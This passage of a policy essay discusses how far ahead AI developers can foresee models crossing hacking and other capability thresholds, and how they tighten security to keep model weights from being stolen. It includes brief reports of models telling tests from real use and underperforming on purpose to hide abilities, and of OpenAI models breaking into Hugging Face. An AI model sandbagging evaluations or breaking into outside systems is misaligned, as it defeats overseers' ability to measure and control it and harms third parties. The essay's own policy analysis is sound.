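The next threshold came with less warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its model Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September, 25 days later, that the model did meet the threshold. The step from High to Critical had taken about seven months.

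OpenAI spent part of those 25 days checking that Astra's scores were genuine. Because Astra might have read about the known flaws in ExploitBench during training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's engine that had become public between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it discovered new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

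These 25 days measure how long OpenAI took to confirm what Astra could do, not how far ahead it predicted that Astra would cross the threshold. Astra probably had most of this ability by 7 August, though further training may have added to it, so the August warning probably came too late for anyone trying to protect Astra before it crossed. A thief who copied the weights that day and needed a month to get them working could have used them from 7 September, less than a week after the declaration.

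Four months earlier, Mythos Preview had already shown how well a model could find and exploit zero-days. A developer can learn from a competitor's model that a threshold is close, so any company a few months behind the leader gets at least that much notice. The leader doesn't get this warning, because no competitor's model is ahead of its own.

Publishing a warning can also help attackers choose a target. In its August announcement, OpenAI told every intelligence agency which unreleased model was most worth stealing, weeks before it had finished assessing that model. Pachocki similarly says that log-perplexity gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. A developer could warn a government privately, but then the people who maintain vulnerable software might not hear the warning.

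### False alarms and precautionary labels

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3 Codex as High out of precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something similar with biology in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. "Cannot rule out" is a deliberately low standard, so some of these models were probably below the threshold.

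Even a fairly good test produces many false alarms when crossings are rare. Suppose ten of every 100 new models have crossed a threshold, and a test catches nine of them but also flags 18 of the other 90. Only a third of its 27 alarms are correct. If the developer gives the flagged models a second, independent test that is equally good, nearly 70 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct, but the two tests together miss about two of the ten crossings instead of one.

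A developer that raises its security at the first alarm and relaxes it if a second test is negative gets most of the benefit of both acting early and waiting for confirmation. When one alarm in three is correct, acting at once is worthwhile if responding to a correct alarm prevents more than three times the harm that each response causes. OpenAI roughly followed this order with Astra, and AISI's later tests, in which Astra took over a well-protected simulated network, suggest that the alarm was right.

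Precautionary labels make the record hard to judge. If a company adds safeguards and nothing bad happens, outsiders can't tell whether the model was harmless or the safeguards worked. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early or leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

Missed threshold crossings are even harder to count. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. OpenAI's framework has testers work around deliberate underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. This reduces missed crossings but increases false alarms.

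### Which thresholds can be seen coming

People can foresee that models will cross a hacking threshold, but they can't accurately predict when. By late 2025 anyone following AISI's or OpenAI's results could see that models would soon be able to carry out serious attacks. Yet predictions based on the best public trend were off by more than a year about when models would manage eight-hour tasks. A developer that runs frequent tests, uses extra computation and sets an alert well below the threshold might get one to three months' notice before its own model crosses it, while outsiders should expect only weeks of notice or none.

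It is much easier to predict when a hacking ability will spread than when it will first appear. Once the leading closed model has the ability, forecasters can use the usual lag of open-weight models to estimate, to within several months, when criminals and weaker states will get it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time until such abilities are widely available a "defender's window". This forecast helps the people who fix software, but it comes too late to protect the leading model's weights before that model crosses the threshold.

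Threats to nuclear deterrence should be visible years ahead if they need new hardware, but not if they need only a model that can find missile launchers in images a state already has. Economic thresholds that depend on widespread adoption should also take years to reach, and ordinary statistics would show much of the change as it happened.

Automated AI research is the hardest threshold to recognise from outside the company. The developer can see the share of work its models lead, which rose steeply at Anthropic during 2026. That share rises before research speeds up, so it could give the company months of notice, but governments and the public see only what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could produce a sudden run of advances in training methods as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. If those advances made the next model far more capable, trends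 from earlier models would be a poor guide to when it would cross the other thresholds.

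## Raising security before a threshold is crossed

With one to three months' notice of a crossing, a developer can prepare to protect the model during the period when stealing it would help a rival most. In the worked example, that period runs from the crossing at month 0 until the rival has its own model at month 6. Strict security has to last all six months. If it lapses at month 2, a thief who would otherwise have settled for an older, weaker model may get the better one.

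### What developers have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all promise stronger protection as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls for any model at the High level, starting during development. Staff may access only what their jobs require, security teams must watch for intrusions around the clock, and outside auditors must check the controls regularly.

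The framework describes these controls as protection against external and internal adversaries but, unlike RAND's levels, doesn't specify which kinds of attacker. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI means to keep out an intelligence agency or only a criminal gang.

OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what these would be.

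Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy follows the same principle. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the policy requires increasingly strict security as models reach set levels of risk. Google DeepMind likewise ties extra protection to its critical capability levels. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

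Anthropic's exception matters for theft because the competitor that triggers it may not be the thief. Suppose Anthropic leads OpenAI by one month and China by seven. Anthropic would have no duty to pause, because it would have no significant lead over OpenAI, yet a Chinese thief could gain up to seven months by stealing the weights.

Anthropic's proposals for the whole industry are more explicit about attackers. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls weights valuable targets for well-resourced states and asks developers to protect their entire development environment against threats from outside and inside the company. Developers would also have to share details of their security with a government agency on request. The proposed rules don't commit Anthropic to a particular level of security for a particular model.

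### Weeks of warning, years of work

Some security measures take days or weeks. A developer can cut the number of people with access to a model, stop running it on weakly protected machines and search its network for intruders.

Security that can stop the most capable states takes much longer to build. RAND expected some measures at its highest security level to take years. In 2024 it urged developers to start investing immediately, and to invest far more than they seemed likely to.

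*AI Security Priorities* ranks two measures that are slow to put in place among the ten most important in the field. One is confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to keep weights secret even while the model is running. The other is a tamper-proof module, a device built specifically to hold weights. The module still had to be designed in 2026, and no developer can design, manufacture and install new hardware in a month.

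Warning times have been far too short for this kind of work. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in hacking in about seven months, and the company confirmed Astra's rating 25 days after its first public warning. At that pace, if the hardware takes three years to build, a developer that starts when its models reach High would finish more than two years after they reach Critical. Developers therefore have to start the slow measures regardless of test results and can leave only the quick ones until a warning comes.

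### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

When OpenAI became worried about Astra, it was already tightening its security after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The table combines three of OpenAI's announcements. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused or restarted |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused frontier models on research machines where they could run code or use tools that reach the internet; paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
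| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements |
| 18 August | Many Astra tasks still paused; largest planned run of reinforcement learning still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold |

On 7 August, OpenAI had just tested Astra, so the company's machines already held at least one checkpoint strong enough to cause alarm. The pause could reduce the number of places where Astra was running and delay stronger versions, but it couldn't undo any earlier copying.

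It is unclear how much the pause did to prevent theft. OpenAI's new requirements included better protection and encryption of weights, but most of the measures it has described are meant to stop models from escaping or attacking other systems. Some of these also protect against theft. For example, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now disconnects its frontier training computers from the internet, which should make it harder to send out terabytes of weights.

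OpenAI continued some training of Astra under the stricter controls, and it judged the safeguards good enough for release on the same day that it confirmed the Critical rating. That timing is defensible, because the company had spent the intervening weeks defining the controls that its framework lacked. But OpenAI both set the standard and decided that it had met it, all within 25 days.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI reports high costs and delays to its research. Monitoring alone takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Slowing down also puts OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI complains it must make such choices without knowing whether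 other laboratories follow comparable standards.

### Security lapses in the autumn of 2026

The leading developers were still struggling with much simpler security problems. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, US authorities charged one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, with installing it. A court filing also accuses him of using an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A hidden microphone can pick up plans and research ideas but not weights, and nothing public about the case suggests that he took any.

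Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one shared repository. Three said that OpenAI had not regularly checked for security flaws in its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

OpenAI replies that it now reviews these tools regularly, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It also says the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and reached the shared repository and other internal systems. There is no evidence that they obtained weights. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources,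 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

Anthropic had a similar breach. In late October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. This is apparently the test Mowshowitz describes, in which friendly hackers got in through flaws in other companies' software. Anthropic said the exposed data included some business contacts and basic account records. Nobody has shown that it also included model weights.

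A spy who can read a company's messages and code may learn when a valuable model is nearly ready, where it is stored and who has access to it. None of these cases proves that a spy could have copied a frontier model, though, because developers usually guard weights more closely than messages or code.

### How a late increase in security can fail

A developer that waits for a test result before tightening security may act too late. In the worked example, if the developer notices two months late that the model has crossed the threshold, the thief has had two months to steal it at its most valuable. Setting an alert well below the threshold reduces this risk but causes more false alarms.

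Stronger protection at the edge of the network won't stop an intruder who is already inside and waiting for a better model. Moving the most sensitive work to new machines on a separate network may stop them, because access to the old network doesn't automatically give access to the new one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. A spy on the staff could still have access to the new machines, so the number of people with access has to be small.

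Extra protection can also show a spy which model is worth stealing, even if the company announces nothing. Someone who reads internal messages will notice that engineers have moved to security work and that training has stopped. A developer can hide this signal by taking the same precautions for every large training run, whether or not it expects the model to cross a threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes some way towards this, arguing that a developer should have to document its safeguards before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. But the more runs such precautions cover, the closer their burden comes to that of constant high security.

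### Constant security or a temporary increase

The choice between the two depends mostly on how much strict security slows research. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and, at its normal pace, would cross a threshold in 18 months. The table uses invented slowdowns to show how many months of progress the leader would lose to strict security by six months after the crossing.

| When strict security applies | Research 5% slower | Research 20% slower |
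|---|---|---|
| From the start | 1.2 months | 5.7 months |
| From three months of work before the crossing | 0.5 months | 2.0 months |

If strict security slows research by 20 per cent, keeping it in place constantly uses up nearly the whole lead. If it slows research by 5 per cent, constant security adds less than a month of delay compared with temporary security. That extra delay seems worth accepting to avoid having to forecast the crossing, since temporary security works only if the forecast is roughly right. If the crossing comes six months earlier than expected, temporary security starts three months after it.

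Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure for the slowdown, but people who have worked there suggest it is large. Karnofsky thought the necessary measures were incompatible with fast development, and Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Reuters, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Both were describing protection against the most determined states. Less demanding measures, such as restricting who can read the code, may slow research much less.

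### Postponing the training run

A developer that postpones training a model can finish its security work before there are weights to steal. OpenAI couldn't do this with Astra.

Anthropic chose this option in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The purpose was to protect the weights better and to make the model's behaviour more reliable. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing some outside software with its own, which should leave fewer routes like the one into its Slack.

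A developer that delays crossing a threshold to raise its security gives up part of its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "substantial", because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. In the worked example, a leader that crosses the threshold six weeks later while its rival keeps going has a lead of four and a half months instead of six. The longest possible window for a thief also shrinks by six weeks, but only because the rival is closer to having its own model.

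Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. It also notes that Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so the article accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, which suggests that investors weren't worried about the cost, although index funds had to buy the shares that day.

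Withholding a finished model is a poor substitute for postponing its training, because the weights can be stolen once they exist. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding Mythos from February to June. Its weights could still have been stolen during those months.

A related proposal, to delay developers' own use of their new models, could help a thief. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. A state that stole the model on the first day of the wait, and needed a month to get it running, could use it for research one to two months before the developer did. Such a rule would make security most important in the weeks after training.

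Six weeks is enough time to restrict access and move work to safer machines, but not to build new hardware. A delay therefore works best for a developer that has already started the slow measures and needs a little longer to finish the quick ones. Amodei wants the law to block the training of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security improve too. If every American developer had to follow that rule, none would fall behind the others by waiting, but all would still lose ground to China.
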